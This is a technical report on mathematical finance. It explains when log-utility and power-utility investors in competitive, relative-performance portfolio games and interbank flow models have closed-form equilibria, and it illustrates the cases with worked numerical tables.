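The formula depends mainly on flows being linear in log wealth. Han and Hu also try flows proportional to the cube of a bank's gap from the average, for which no explicit solution is available even with an ordinary quadratic cost. Their numerical method still finds a plausible equilibrium for 50 banks, in which extreme log reserves are rarer than under a normal distribution.

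When flows balance in money instead of in logarithms, a power bank in a very large group with independent stocks should hold the Merton fraction of X + H in stock, where H is the value of the money it will receive, as defined earlier for log banks. At a flow rate of 0.5 and with one year to go, a bank with γ = 3 and average wealth would hold 112% of its wealth in stock, compared with 90% if the flows balanced in logarithms.

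Expected returns, volatilities and flow rates can change over time, as long as the banks know the changes in advance. If they vary randomly, they generally become additional variables in the value function. The other banks' fractions also must not depend on wealth, or the exponent would no longer be linear.

Interest on loans makes the formula more complicated, but the problem can still be solved. Suppose the interest rate is 2%, the stocks are independent, the group is very large and c is 1. A bank with γ = 3 borrows until about 17 months before the end, then invests exactly its own wealth until eight months before the end, when it starts to hold cash. How much it borrows at a given date depends on the flow rate, so the central bank would generally have to consider the flows when setting the interest rate, which it did not have to do with log banks.

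Sudden jumps in stock prices would also leave the best fraction independent of wealth, but one would usually have to calculate it numerically. If banks closed when their wealth fell below some level, the exponential value function would no longer solve the problem, because it does not match the value of a closed bank at that level. Maheshwari and Sarantsev count banks that fall below such a level as defaults but keep them in the system.

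The bank must also care about wealth at only one date. If it paid dividends every year and had power utility over each one, the flows would give each payment date its own weights, and the value function would be a sum of different exponentials. The best fraction for next year's dividend would differ from the best one for a dividend in ten years, and the bank's compromise between them would depend on every bank's wealth. A log bank doesn't have to compromise, because a sum of linear functions is still linear and the same portfolio is best for every date.

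## Investors who compare their wealth with others

Investors can affect one another even when no money passes between them. A fund manager may care how rival funds do, because clients move savings to top-ranked funds and employers pay bonuses for beating the average. Lacker and Zariphopoulou model a group of such managers as a game, in which log investors again choose as if they were alone. The numerical examples below and any formulas without a named source are original to this report.

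### The game

Each manager trades a safe bond and one stock that the others do not trade. Lacker and Zariphopoulou cite several reasons for such specialization, including familiarity and the cost of learning about other assets. The price of each stock follows

dS/S = μ dt + ν dW + σ dB,

where B is the common noise and W is specific to the stock. The total variance is σ² + ν². If ν is zero and every stock has the same μ and σ, the managers are in effect all trading a single stock.

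A manager with final wealth X maximises the expected CRRA utility of

X/X̄^θ,

where X̄ is the geometric mean of all the managers' final wealth. The competition weight θ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the manager cares about the comparison. At θ = 0 only the manager's own wealth matters, and at θ = 1 only the ratio X/X̄ matters. At θ = 0.5, if the geometric mean rises by 21%, a manager's own wealth must rise by 10% for the manager to be as satisfied as before.

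The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so these managers compare returns, as fund rankings do, rather than dollars. Using the geometric mean also makes the game solvable. If each manager holds a constant fraction in stock, the geometric mean of their wealth follows the same kind of random process as a single investor's wealth, which is generally not true of the arithmetic mean.

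### Why log investors ignore the comparison

For log utility, the objective is the expected value of log X − θ log X̄. In a group of n managers, manager i's own log wealth makes up 1/n of log X̄, so the objective is

(1 − θ/n) log X_i − (θ/n) × (the sum of the other managers' log wealths).

The manager cannot affect the second term, and the first is a positive multiple of the manager's own log wealth. The best risky fraction is therefore μ/(σ² + ν²), as it would be without rivals. The number of managers, the correlation between their stocks and the other managers' preferences do not affect it. As in the bank model, this result assumes that the other managers do not adjust their portfolios in response to manager i's results.

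Lacker and Zariphopoulou's statement that log investors "are not competitive" describes only how those investors behave. In a large group, a log manager with θ = 1 still dislikes a doubling of everyone else's wealth as much as a halving of their own, but changing their portfolio would not help.

A log manager also needs no information about rivals. Other managers in the game must know everyone's preferences and the properties of the stocks each manager trades. Lacker and Zariphopoulou call this requirement a considerable limitation, but defend it partly by noting that funds publish their returns.

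### The equilibrium for power utility

Suppose that the group is very large and each manager holds a constant fraction in stock. The specific noises cancel in the average, so log X̄ responds only to the common noise. Its volatility, s, is the average of σπ over the group. Over one year, log X − θ log X̄ is normally distributed, and its variance is

(πσ − θs)² + π²ν².

A manager with power utility maximises the mean plus p/2 times the variance, as the power-utility banks did, where p = 1 − 1/δ and δ is the manager's risk tolerance. The part of the mean that depends on π is πμ − π²(σ² + ν²)/2. Setting the derivative to zero gives

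π = δμ/(σ² + ν²) − θ(δ − 1)σs/(σ² + ν²).

The first term is the Merton fraction, and the second is the effect of competition.

It remains to find s. Multiplying the formula by σ and averaging over the group gives s = φ − ψs, where φ is the average of δμσ/(σ² + ν²) and ψ is the average of θ(δ − 1)σ²/(σ² + ν²). Therefore s = φ/(1 + ψ), and the equilibrium is

π = δμ/(σ² + ν²) − θ(δ − 1)σφ/[(σ² + ν²)(1 + ψ)].

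(Lacker and Zariphopoulou's informal version of this limit has 1 − ψ in place of 1 + ψ, but their theorem has the correct sign.) The quantity 1 + ψ is always positive because δ is positive and θ is at most 1, so the game has exactly one equilibrium in which everyone's fraction is constant.

The proof uses the HJB equation, with the group's wealth Y as an extra variable. For log utility, the value function is log x − θ log y plus a term that depends only on time, so the value of an extra dollar does not depend on y and there is no hedging demand. For power utility, the value of an extra dollar varies with y, and the competition term is a hedging demand against changes in the group's wealth.

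When all the managers are identical and share one stock, the equilibrium simplifies to

π = δμ/(σ²[1 + θ(δ − 1)]).

With γ = 1/δ, this is the Merton fraction of an investor with relative risk aversion (1 − θ)γ + θ, a weighted average of γ and 1. Competition therefore moves every group of identical investors towards the log portfolio. The table shows this effect for the stock in the running example.

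| Risk aversion γ | Risk tolerance δ | θ = 0 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 400% | 267% | 200% |
| 1 (log utility) | 1 | 200% | 200% | 200% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% | 133% | 200% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 40% | 67% | 200% |

Identical managers who start with equal wealth and hold the same fraction of the same stock always end with equal wealth, so X/X̄^θ equals X^(1−θ). At θ = 0.5, each manager's utility depends on the square root of wealth. This makes a cautious manager less sensitive to losses, much as the flows in the bank model did. It also means that these managers could not do better by agreeing on a common policy, because the equilibrium fraction is the best one for X^(1−θ).

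The last column follows from the numéraire property of the log-optimal portfolio. If everyone else holds that portfolio, the expected ratio of a manager's final wealth to the group's is at most 1, whatever portfolio the manager chooses. A manager who cares only about this ratio, and dislikes risk in it, can therefore do no better than hold the same portfolio, which makes the ratio exactly 1. This argument works for any increasing, concave utility function, not only for power utility. Bell and Cover studied a contest between two investors that led to the same portfolio.

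### Why the effect changes sign at δ = 1

In a single shared stock, let m be the average fraction that the group holds. We can rewrite the formula for the best holding as

π = θm + δ(μ/σ² − θm).

A holding of θm removes all the risk in X/X̄^θ, because the manager's log wealth then moves as much as θ log X̄. An extremely cautious manager would hold θm. Other managers add δ times the difference between the log portfolio, μ/σ², and θm. A manager with δ = 0.5 therefore moves halfway from θm to the log portfolio, and one with δ = 2 moves twice the full distance. A log manager has δ = 1 and holds μ/σ² whatever the values of θ and m.

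If the group buys more stock, the starting point θm rises. Managers with δ below 1 then hold more, because their holdings stay partly tied to θm. Those with δ above 1 hold less, because they overshoot by less or begin to overshoot in the other direction. At θ = 0.5, the best holdings are as follows.

| Group's average holding | γ = 2 | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 200% | 400% |
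| 200% | 150% | 200% | 300% |
| 400% | 200% | 200% | 200% |

The value of an extra dollar explains the same pattern. When the group gets richer, a manager falls behind, so a gain in relative wealth is worth more to the manager, but each dollar adds less to relative wealth. The first effect is stronger for managers with γ above 1. They value an extra dollar more when the group is rich, so they hold more of a stock that rises with the group's wealth. The second effect is stronger for managers with γ below 1, and the two effects cancel for managers with log utility.

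### Mixed groups

The table shows the stock holdings of individual managers, who can behave in surprising ways when they differ from the rest of the group. The group's average risk tolerance is 2, its average competition weight is 0.2, and the two are uncorrelated across managers. The group then holds 333% in stock on average.

| Risk aversion γ | θ = 0 | θ = 0.6 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 600% | 200% | −67% |
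| 0.5 | 400% | 200% | 67% |
| 1 (log utility) | 200% | 200% | 200% |
| 2 | 100% | 200% | 267% |
| 5 | 40% | 200% | 307% |

In the last column, the most cautious manager holds the most stock and the boldest sells it short. Copying the group is safe for a manager who cares only about relative wealth, even though the group is borrowing heavily. The bold manager shorts the stock because the group holds more of it than would maximize growth. Measured in units of the group's wealth, each extra dollar of stock has an expected return of μ − σ²m, or about −5.3% a year.

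Lacker and Zariphopoulou explain the short position in a similar way. If others have very large long positions, a competitive manager who bought a moderate amount would fall behind whenever the stock rose. Shorting the stock lets the manager get ahead when it falls.

This reversal depends on how competitive the other managers are. For a manager with θ = 0.75 in a group whose average risk tolerance is 2, greater risk tolerance means holding less stock if the group's average θ is below 0.5, and more if it is above. When the other managers are more competitive, they hold less stock on average, so the manager's starting point, θm, falls below the log portfolio.

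### Common noise and group size

In a large group, competition affects power investors only through the noise their stocks share. If all the noise is specific to individual stocks, the group's average wealth is predictable, and everyone holds the Merton fraction. For identical managers whose stocks have the same total volatility and a correlation of ρ, the effective risk aversion is (1 − θρ)γ + θρ. With γ = 2 and θ = 0.5, managers who would invest 100% of their wealth in their stock if the stocks were independent invest 114% at a correlation of 0.5 and 133% at a correlation of 1.

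Correlation had the opposite role in the bank model, because flows insure a bank against its own losses, whereas a manager who compares their wealth with others wants to share the group's losses.

In a small group, a manager's specific noise also affects the average. Lacker and Zariphopoulou show that this multiplies ν² by 1 + (δ − 1)θ/n in each manager's formula. Two managers with γ = 2, θ = 0.5 and independent stocks would each hold 114%, compared with 100% in a very large group. With a single shared stock, ν is zero, so the formula doesn't depend on group size. Group size also doesn't matter for log managers, because δ − 1 is zero.

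The equilibrium portfolio also stays the same when investors spend money while they invest and compare their spending as well as their final wealth. *Mean Field Games for Optimal Investment Under Relative Performance Criteria* (Parashar, 2023) describes this extension by Lacker and Soret, which adds only a spending rule.

### Stocks that jump

Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Relative Investment Games in a Jump Diffusion Market*, add sudden price jumps to the game. Some jumps affect one stock and others affect all of them. Suppose there are only common jumps, which arrive at an average rate of λ a year and change the stock price by a proportion β. A log manager's best fraction then solves

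μ − (σ² + ν²)π + λβ[1/(1 + πβ) − 1] = 0,

where μ is the expected return including the average effect of the jumps. The equation contains nothing about the other managers, so the game splits into a separate problem for each of them, even though the jumps hit everyone at once.

If the example stock loses half its value once every 50 years on average but still has an expected return of 8%, the log manager's holding falls from 200% to 141%. A manager who still held 200% would lose everything in the first crash.

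For power utility, Lu and colleagues obtain a system of nonlinear equations that links all the managers and generally has no explicit solution. The system simplifies when the managers are identical and invest in the same single stock. Each then behaves like a single investor with risk aversion (1 − θ)γ + θ, as in the game without jumps. With the same crash risk, a manager with γ = 0.5 would hold 192% of wealth in the stock alone and 168% in a group with θ = 0.5, which is closer to the log manager's 141%.

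Lu and colleagues also examine whether the constant equilibrium is the only one. Lacker and Zariphopoulou proved uniqueness only among equilibria with constant strategies, and nobody has proved that no other equilibria exist. Lu and colleagues trained neural networks to find strategies that could depend on time and on every manager's wealth. The networks converged to the constant equilibrium, which suggests but does not prove that it is the only one. The question matters little for log managers, because a manager's best strategy is the same against any strategies that do not react to the manager's own results.

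### Fund managers who share an index fund

In Guan, Hu and Liang (2025), in *N-Player and Mean Field Games Among Fund Managers Considering Excess Logarithmic Returns*, each manager has a private risky asset and can also buy a public one, such as an index fund. Managers judge themselves by their log return R minus θ times the average log return R̄, and maximise the expected value of

−exp[−(R − θR̄)/δ].

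This is power utility in another form, like the central bank's utility in the bank model. If all the managers start with $1, the expression equals −(X/X̄^θ)^(−1/δ), which is power utility of relative wealth with γ = 1 + 1/δ. Guan and colleagues note that their model without the public asset is mathematically the same as Lacker and Zariphopoulou's.

Their δ therefore has a different meaning from the δ used so far. They call it a risk-aversion coefficient, although a higher δ means less risk aversion. Relative risk tolerance is δ/(1 + δ), which is always below 1, so every manager in this game is more cautious than a log investor. Log utility is the limit as δ becomes infinite, when the manager cares only about the average excess return and not about its risk.

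With very many managers, competition affects how much each invests in the public asset but not in the private one. The group's average return and the public asset's return both depend only on the common noise, so the public asset is ideal for keeping up with the group.

Suppose the public asset has the return and volatility of the example stock, and each private asset has an expected return of 4%, a volatility of 20% and only specific noise. If all the managers have γ = 3, each puts 33% in the private asset whatever the value of θ. The public holding rises from 67% at θ = 0 to 100% at θ = 0.5 and 200% at θ = 1. In a group of two with θ = 0.5, the private holding would also rise, from 33% to 40%, because each manager's specific noise then affects the average.

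Guan and colleagues also solve a version in which managers trade off the mean of the excess log return against its variance. The equilibrium portfolios are the same if the penalty for variance is 1/δ, because log returns are normally distributed when the fractions are constant.

### Ratios to the arithmetic average

If managers compare their wealth with the ordinary average, A, instead of the geometric mean, a log manager's objective becomes log X − θ log A. In a very large group, or if A leaves out the manager's own wealth, the manager cannot affect the second term, so the log result still holds exactly.

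In a small group whose average includes the manager, the result fails. If the manager owns a share w of the group's total wealth, an extra 1% of the manager's wealth raises A by about w%. The gain from it is therefore proportional to 1 − θw, which shrinks as the manager gets richer relative to the others. This makes a log manager wary of moving away from the group. If everyone trades the same stock and the others hold a fraction m, the best fraction just before the final date is

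π = [(1 − θw)μ/σ² + θw(1 − w)m]/(1 − θw²),

which is a weighted average of the log portfolio and the others' holding. For managers with equal wealth and θ = 1, it gives the following results.

| Number of managers | Others hold 0% | Others hold 200% | Others hold 400% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 133% | 200% | 267% |
| 10 | 182% | 200% | 218% |
| 100 | 198% | 200% | 202% |

A log manager in this game can no longer ignore the other managers, although the effect is small in a group of a hundred. If all the managers have log utility and trade the same stock, a holding of 200% is still an equilibrium over any horizon, by the numéraire property. If two log managers with equal wealth and θ = 1 instead trade independent stocks, each would hold only 133% just before the final date, because neither can use their own stock to follow the other's gains.

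For power utility, Lacker and Zariphopoulou's method of solution fails with the arithmetic average, even in a large group, because, as they point out, the ratio of a manager's wealth to this average no longer follows an equation of its own.

### Differences in wealth

Investors can also compare wealth by subtraction, with utility depending on X − θX̄, where X̄ is now the arithmetic average. Unlike the logarithm of a ratio, log(X − θX̄) does not split into separate terms.

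It also requires X to stay above θX̄ with certainty. At θ = 1, every investor would have to finish above the average, which is impossible. Lacker and Zariphopoulou warn that the problem could have only trivial or meaningless solutions. For θ below 1, the problem makes sense for investors who start with more than θ times the average wealth. At θ = 0.5, someone with $40 in a group that averages $100 has no acceptable strategy.

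*On the optimal portfolio problem with partial information* (Souganidis and Zariphopoulou, 2026) solves a general version of this game for a very large group of investors. They all have the same utility function and trade the same stock, whose expected return they must estimate from its price. Each investor's utility depends on X − C, where C can be any function of how wealth is distributed across the group, not just a multiple of the average.

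They treat C as a debt the investor must pay at the end. Because everyone trades the same stock and there is no other source of randomness, an investor can set aside enough money to reproduce C exactly by trading, then invest the rest as if there were no other investors. Unlike an ordinary debt, C depends on what all the investors do, so its price today and their strategies have to be found together.

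When C is θX̄, the price is simply θ times the group's current average wealth. Let a(x) be the dollar amount of stock that an investor with wealth x would hold without competition. In equilibrium, an investor in the game holds

a(x − θX̄) + [θ/(1 − θ)] × (the group's average of a(x − θX̄)).

With exponential utility, a is the same at every level of wealth, so the holding is a/(1 − θ). Competition therefore always increases the holding, and doubles it at θ = 0.5. Lacker and Zariphopoulou also found that competition raises risk-taking under exponential utility, and that no equilibrium with constant holdings exists if everyone trades one stock and has θ = 1.

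Log and power investors hold an amount proportional to their wealth, so a(x) = fx for some fraction f. The formula then gives

f(x − θX̄) + θfX̄ = fx,

and θ disappears. Everyone holds the same fraction as without competition, and this is true for every γ, provided that the whole group has the same one. Souganidis and Zariphopoulou's theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes utility functions that allow negative wealth. They leave utilities that require positive wealth for future work, but expect a solution of the same form for investors who can afford to set aside the price of C.

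Log investors cannot ignore the group, even though the equilibrium is unchanged. Suppose the average wealth is $100, θ is 0.5, and a log investor also has $100. The investor treats $50 as a debt and invests the other $50 as if alone, which means holding $100 of stock. To reproduce the debt, the investor also needs half as much stock as the others hold on average. The investor's total stock holding is therefore $100 if the others hold only cash, $200 if they hold $200 of stock each, as they do in equilibrium, and $300 if they hold $400 each.

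In a mixed group, even the equilibrium changes. If half the investors have log utility and half have γ = 5, and all start with $100, the log investors begin with 160% in stock instead of 200%, and the others with 80% instead of 40%. *Nash equilibria for relative investors via no-arbitrage arguments* (2021) studies such games for any number of investors in a very general market. It stresses two assumptions that this example also needs: everyone has access to the same investments, and relative wealth is measured as a difference.

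### Minimum targets and worst cases

Competition can also be modelled as a constraint. In *Relative portfolio optimization via a value at risk based constraint* (2025), each of two investors maximises the expected utility of their own wealth, subject to a minimum probability of finishing with more than a certain fraction of the other's wealth. The solutions for log and power utility differ significantly.

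A log investor who must finish with more than, say, 90% of a rival's wealth still has to take the rival into account, because the rival's wealth appears in the constraint, though not in the objective. Two log investors with equal wealth and the same opportunities can hold their usual portfolios, since they finish with equal wealth and both meet the target. But a log investor may have to change portfolio if the rival starts with much more money or takes a very different position.

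*Robust Nash Equilibria in Competitive Investment and Consumption Games with Relative Performance* (2026) studies investors who do not trust any single model of the market and prepare for the worst one. Competition changes their portfolios, but it changes which model is worst only when they care strongly about relative performance. High volatility is then not necessarily the worst case, because it may hurt their competitors more.

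Comparing wealth with others can change even a log investor's holdings. Suppose that the example stock's volatility could be anywhere between 20% and 40% at any time, and that investors choose their holdings before they know it. A log investor who prepares for the worst case would hold 50% in the stock if alone, since high volatility is always worse for someone who owns stock. If the investor instead belongs to a large group and cares only about relative wealth (θ = 1), the worst case depends on what the group holds. High volatility is the worst case for an investor who holds more stock than the group, because it lowers the investor's growth more than the group's. Low volatility is the worst case for one who holds less. When the group holds 100%, the investor also holds 100%, because holding either more or less would make the worst case worse. Any common holding between 50% and 200% is an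 equilibrium.

The objective is still log X − θ log X̄, and the investor still cannot affect X̄. But the worst case for the difference is generally not the worst case for each term, so the investor can no longer maximise the first term and ignore the second.

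## Why power utility rarely gives formulas in random markets

The equilibrium for competing managers has a formula because expected returns and volatilities are constant in that game. *Mean Field Portfolio Games* (Fu and Zhou, 2022) keeps the same objective, the expected utility of X/X̄^θ, but lets μ, σ and ν vary randomly. A log manager still ignores the others and holds μ_t/(σ_t² + ν_t²), and the equilibrium is unique.

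A manager with power utility now has two reasons to look ahead. Random changes in the market affect both what the manager can earn later, as they did for a single investor, and how rich the group will be. The resulting portfolio usually has no formula. Numerical examples and formulas without a named source are this report's own calculations.

### Equations that run backwards

Finding the portfolio requires solving a backward stochastic differential equation (BSDE), the kind of equation Zhang used for price impact. Its solution Y gives the value at earlier dates of a random final amount.

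Suppose a coin toss decides whether Y ends at 3 or at 1. If Y is simply the expected final amount, it is 2 before the toss, and the toss moves it by 1 in either direction. The size of this movement is a second unknown, called Z. In continuous time, the equation is

dY = −F dt + Z dW, with Y_T given,

where F is a known function of Y and Z.

One equation can determine both Y and Z because Y_t may depend only on information available at time t. For example, if F is zero and the final amount is W_T², the solution is Y_t = W_t² + T − t, with Z_t = 2W_t. Setting Y_t = W_T² at all times, with Z = 0, would also satisfy the equation, but W_T is not known before time T.

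### The best response

Suppose that all the managers trade the same stock, so that W is the only source of noise, and take the path of average wealth X̄ as given. Fu and Zhou find a manager's best response with the martingale optimality principle. The idea is to construct a process

R_t = (1/p) X_t^p e^(Y_t)

that equals the manager's utility at the final date, never rises on average under any strategy, and stays level on average under one of them. That strategy must be the best, because R starts from the same value under all of them.

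The manager's final utility is (1/p) X_T^p X̄_T^(−pθ), so R has the right final value if

Y_T = −pθ log X̄_T.

By Itô's formula, the average rate of change of R is X^p e^Y times

π(μ + σZ) − ½(1−p)π²σ² + (½Z² − F)/p.

This is largest at

π = (μ + σZ)/((1−p)σ²),

and its largest value is zero if we choose

F = ½Z² + p(μ + σZ)²/(2(1−p)σ²).

Since 1 − p = γ, the best fraction is the Merton fraction μ/(γσ²) plus a hedging demand Z/(γσ). For an investor who ignores the group, Y is p times the future certainty-equivalent log growth, so Z measures how the investor's prospects move with the stock. In the game, Z also depends on how the group's wealth moves.

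When each stock has specific noise as well as common noise, Y can respond to both. Let Z be its response to the specific noise and Z⁰ its response to the common noise. The best fraction is then

π = (μ + νZ + σZ⁰)/(γ(σ² + ν²)).

Choosing the exposures πν and πσ instead of π itself works for a single investor, but Fu and Zhou warn against it in the game. It gives the wrong answer there because a manager with one stock cannot choose the two exposures separately. For identical managers with γ = 2, θ = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5 between their stocks, it would give 117% instead of the correct 114%.

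### A loop between wealth and prospects

To solve for Y, we need average wealth at the final date. That depends on everyone's π, which depends on Z, and Z is part of the solution for Y. We solve for wealth forward from today and for Y backward from the final date, but we need each to find the other. Mathematicians call this a forward-backward system.

At p = 0, the final value of Y is zero and F is ½Z². The solution is Y = 0 and Z = 0, which leaves π = μ/σ². Average wealth never enters the equation, so the loop does not arise for a log manager.

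If μ and σ are constant, the loop remains but is easy to solve. When the other managers hold a fraction m of their wealth in the shared stock, the noise moves log X̄ by mσ dW, so Z = −pθmσ. Take managers with γ = 2 and θ = 0.5, and the stock in the running example. If the others hold 100%, Z = 0.1 and the best response is 125%. If the others hold 125%, the best response is 131%. The responses converge to the known equilibrium of 133%, where Z is constant at 0.133.

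In a random market, Z can differ at every date and after every history. Suppose the earlier asset is again equally likely to return +20% or −10%, and that after a fall, everyone's wealth grows by a further 10.5% for certain. The table shows the best responses when θ is 0.5.

| Others hold | Best holding, γ = 3 | Best holding, γ = 1 (log utility) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 250% |
| 92% | 123% | 250% |
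| 123% | 134% | 250% |
| 140% | 140% | 250% |

With one toss, we have to find only one self-consistent number, but twenty tosses have about a million possible histories, and the holdings along all of them have to be consistent with one another.

Identical managers who trade one stock can avoid the loop. As in the constant-parameter game, they invest like a single investor with risk aversion (1−θ)γ + θ. In the table this is 2, which gives 140%. If θ is 1, everyone holds the log portfolio. Otherwise, finding their portfolio still means solving a single power investor's problem in a random market, and the solution usually has no formula.

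### When an equilibrium exists

Fu and Zhou prove that, under conditions that keep the random quantities from becoming too large, equilibria of the game correspond one to one with solutions of the forward-backward system. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium if the system has exactly one solution.

The squares of Z make this hard to prove. For example, the ordinary equation z = a + z² has no real solution if a is above ¼, and two if a is below. Mathematicians know how to handle squares of Z in a single investor's equation, but in the game the equation also contains averages of Z and Z² across the group.

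The main theorem shows that the game has a unique equilibrium if competition is weak, meaning that no manager's θ is above some positive number θ*. This threshold depends on the horizon, the managers' risk aversion and the market, and the theorem does not specify its size.

The proof first subtracts the solution without competition, so that only the effects of competition remain. It then turns the forward-backward system into a single backward equation, which it can do because average log wealth enters the equation for Y only through its final value, and linearly. In the new equation, θ multiplies every term that involves the rest of the group. If θ is small enough, substituting two different guesses for Z into these terms and solving gives two new guesses that are closer together, so repeating this step leads both to the same solution.

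Weak competition is sufficient for an equilibrium but not always necessary. Identical managers who share a stock have an equilibrium at any θ if the corresponding single investor's problem has a solution. Fu and Zhou also cite Espinosa and Touzi, who found a unique equilibrium for general utility functions when everyone trades the same stocks in a complete market. But some condition is needed in general, since Frei and dos Reis constructed similar games that have no equilibrium.

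Fu and Zhou do obtain a formula when μ, σ and ν change over time and differ between managers but do not depend on the noise in stock prices. Z is then zero, Z⁰ is −pθ times the volatility of the group's average log wealth, and the formula is the one for the constant equilibrium with each date's values in place of the constants. For instance, if volatility is certain to double next year, the managers do not adjust until it does.

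They also prove that this equilibrium is the only one in which the managers' fractions stay within fixed limits, even if strategies can respond to market shocks. For games without jumps, this largely settles whether the constant equilibrium is the only one, a question Lu and colleagues investigated with neural networks. The result assumes that the other managers do not react when one manager changes strategy. Fu and Zhou remark that an equilibrium in which everyone's strategy is a function of everyone's current wealth may not exist in a random market, but that if it does, it must be the same equilibrium.

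The mean-field limit makes these calculations much shorter. In a game with 100 managers, each manager's Y can respond to the common noise and to the specific noise of every stock, so there are 10,100 unknown responses, compared with only two for a representative manager in the limit.

### Adding competition gradually

When θ is small, Fu and Zhou can approximate the equilibrium without solving the whole loop. They write the portfolio as

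π = π₀ + θπ₁ + θ²π₂ + …,

where π₀ is the portfolio without competition. To find π₁, one uses the wealth that the group would have had if nobody competed, which is already known from π₀. This makes the equation for the first correction linear, with no loop. Each later correction uses the ones before it, and the theorem covers any number of terms.

The constant-parameter game has a known exact solution, so it shows how accurate this can be. The table is for identical managers who share the example stock.

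| Risk aversion γ | θ | No competition | With one correction | With two corrections | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 100% | 110% | 111% | 111% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% | 125% | 131% | 133% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 150% | 175% | 200% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 40% | 46% | 47% | 48% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 56% | 62% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 40% | 72% | 98% | 200% |

The approximation works well for weak competition and poorly for cautious managers who compete strongly. The theorem covers only the limit as θ approaches zero and does not give the size of the error for a particular θ. The method also starts from the portfolio without competition, which usually has to be computed numerically in a random market.

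### Three meanings of "intractable"

People may call a problem intractable for very different reasons: its solution has no formula, nobody has proved that a solution exists, or nobody can compute one.

A missing formula is often only an inconvenience. The equation cos x = x has no solution in terms of elementary functions, but with a calculator you can find that x is about 0.739. Similarly, a single power-utility investor in a random market usually has a unique best portfolio, but it has to be computed numerically. It can also be hard to tell whether a formula exists. Maheshwari and Sarantsev thought a formula for power utility was probably impossible in their bank model, but there is one in the simplest case.

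A missing existence proof is more serious. A program that searches for an equilibrium will usually return strategies that may look reasonable even if the game has no equilibrium. One can check that no manager gains much by deviating from these strategies, but this does not prove that an exact equilibrium exists.

Computation is difficult mainly when there are many variables. A table of the value function for ten managers, with 100 possible levels of wealth for each, would have 10²⁰ entries. Han and Hu used neural networks, which avoid such tables, for a lending game with 50 banks. The mean-field limit removes the separate wealth variables, but common noise still makes average wealth random.

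### Spending along the way

When managers compete over spending, the resulting game lacks an existence proof. In *Mean Field Portfolio Games with Consumption* (Fu, 2022), managers spend part of their wealth as they invest. They care about their spending relative to the group's average and about their relative final wealth, and the number α sets the weight on spending.

The formula for π in terms of Z and Z⁰ stays the same. The best spending rate depends on Y, because Y reflects how valuable it is to keep money invested. The backward equation therefore contains exponentials of Y as well as squares of Z and averages over the group. Fu proves that its solutions correspond to the equilibria of the game, but considers the equation too hard to solve in general and leaves the random case to future work.

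If the market parameters do not depend on the noise, the equilibrium is again unique and given by a formula. As in Lacker and Soret's game, spending does not change the portfolio, and spending rates depend on time but not on market shocks. This answers a question Lacker and Soret left open, since they had proved uniqueness only within a narrower class of strategies.

Under the formula, identical managers who share a stock spend like a single investor with risk aversion (1−θ)γ + θ. As competition increases, spending first rises and then falls. With the example stock, a γ of 5, an α of 1 and 25 years remaining, the managers spend 4.5% of wealth a year if θ is 0, 4.8% if it is 0.5, and 3.8% if it is 1.

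As in Merton's model, the market does not affect a log manager's spending rate, and neither do the other managers. The rate is α/(1 + α(T − t)), which is also 3.8% in this example.

### Stocks that can default

*Mean Field Game of Optimal Relative Investment with Jump Risk* (Bo, Wang and Yu, 2021) studies a game whose solution has no general formula but is easy to compute. Each manager's stock can suddenly lose all its value, and every such default makes defaults of other stocks more likely. Despite this contagion, a single default hardly matters in a very large group, and the default rate λ_t follows a path that everyone can calculate in advance.

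Bo and colleagues assume that the managers become identical in the limit and that their relative risk aversion is below 1. They then find an equilibrium in which π_t is the only solution below 1 of

μ + λ_t − λ_t(1 − π)^(−γ) − [γ(σ² + ν²) + θ(1−γ)σ²]π = 0,

where μ includes the average loss from defaults. The managers cannot borrow, because a default would then leave them owing more than they own. The unknown π appears both on its own and inside a power, so for most values of γ one has to solve the equation numerically. A computer can do this almost instantly for each date.

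For log utility, θ disappears and the equation becomes quadratic, so the solution has a formula. Suppose the example stock has a 2% annual default rate, still has an expected return of 8%, and has only common noise apart from defaults. A log manager holds 72% of wealth in it, however competitive the group is. Managers with γ = 0.5 hold 94% if θ is 0 and 90% if θ is 1. Without default risk, they would hold 400% and 200%, respectively. Competition has less effect with default risk partly because each default affects only one manager, so copying the group gives no protection against it.

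If contagion raises the default rate over time, the managers gradually reduce their holdings. They do so without looking ahead, because π_t depends only on the current default rate.

In a finite group the default rates are random, and Bo and colleagues prove that the mean-field strategy is nearly an equilibrium, rather than finding an exact one. The most any manager could gain by deviating shrinks to zero as the group grows, at a rate they calculate.

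### Utility that changes with the market

Another way to obtain formulas is to change what investors maximise. An ordinary investor has a fixed utility function for wealth at the final date and works backwards from it. An investor with a forward utility starts with a utility function for today and lets it change as events unfold. It must change so that expected utility never rises under any strategy and stays constant under the best one. This condition is the martingale optimality principle again, here as part of the definition of the investor's preferences.

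The simplest case is a single investor whose utility at time t is K_t x^p/p, where K starts at 1 and has no noise of its own. For expected utility to stay constant under the best strategy, K must change at the proportional rate −pμ_t²/(2γσ_t²). The best fraction to invest is then μ_t/(γσ_t²), however randomly μ and σ move. The change in K cancels the effect of good investment opportunities on expected utility, so every power investor of this kind is myopic, with no reason to hedge against losing those opportunities. With competition, the constant-equilibrium formula holds with current market values, even in a random market.

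Broux-Quemerais, Matoussi and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal investment and consumption under forward utilities with relative performance concerns*, let K have noise of its own. Stock returns have constant parameters in their model, so the additional randomness is in the managers' preferences. If everyone trades one stock and the volatility of K is δ, their best-response formula becomes

π = (μ + σδ − pθσ²m)/(γσ²),

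where m is the fraction that the others hold. For an ordinary power investor, the hedging term comes from solving a backward equation. Here δ is an input, like risk aversion. Identical managers with γ = 2 and θ = 0.5 hold 133% if δ is 0, 167% if it is 0.1, and 100% if it is −0.1.

Setting p = 0 removes the other managers from the formula but leaves δ in it, so a log investor with this kind of utility still ignores the other managers but no longer holds μ/σ².

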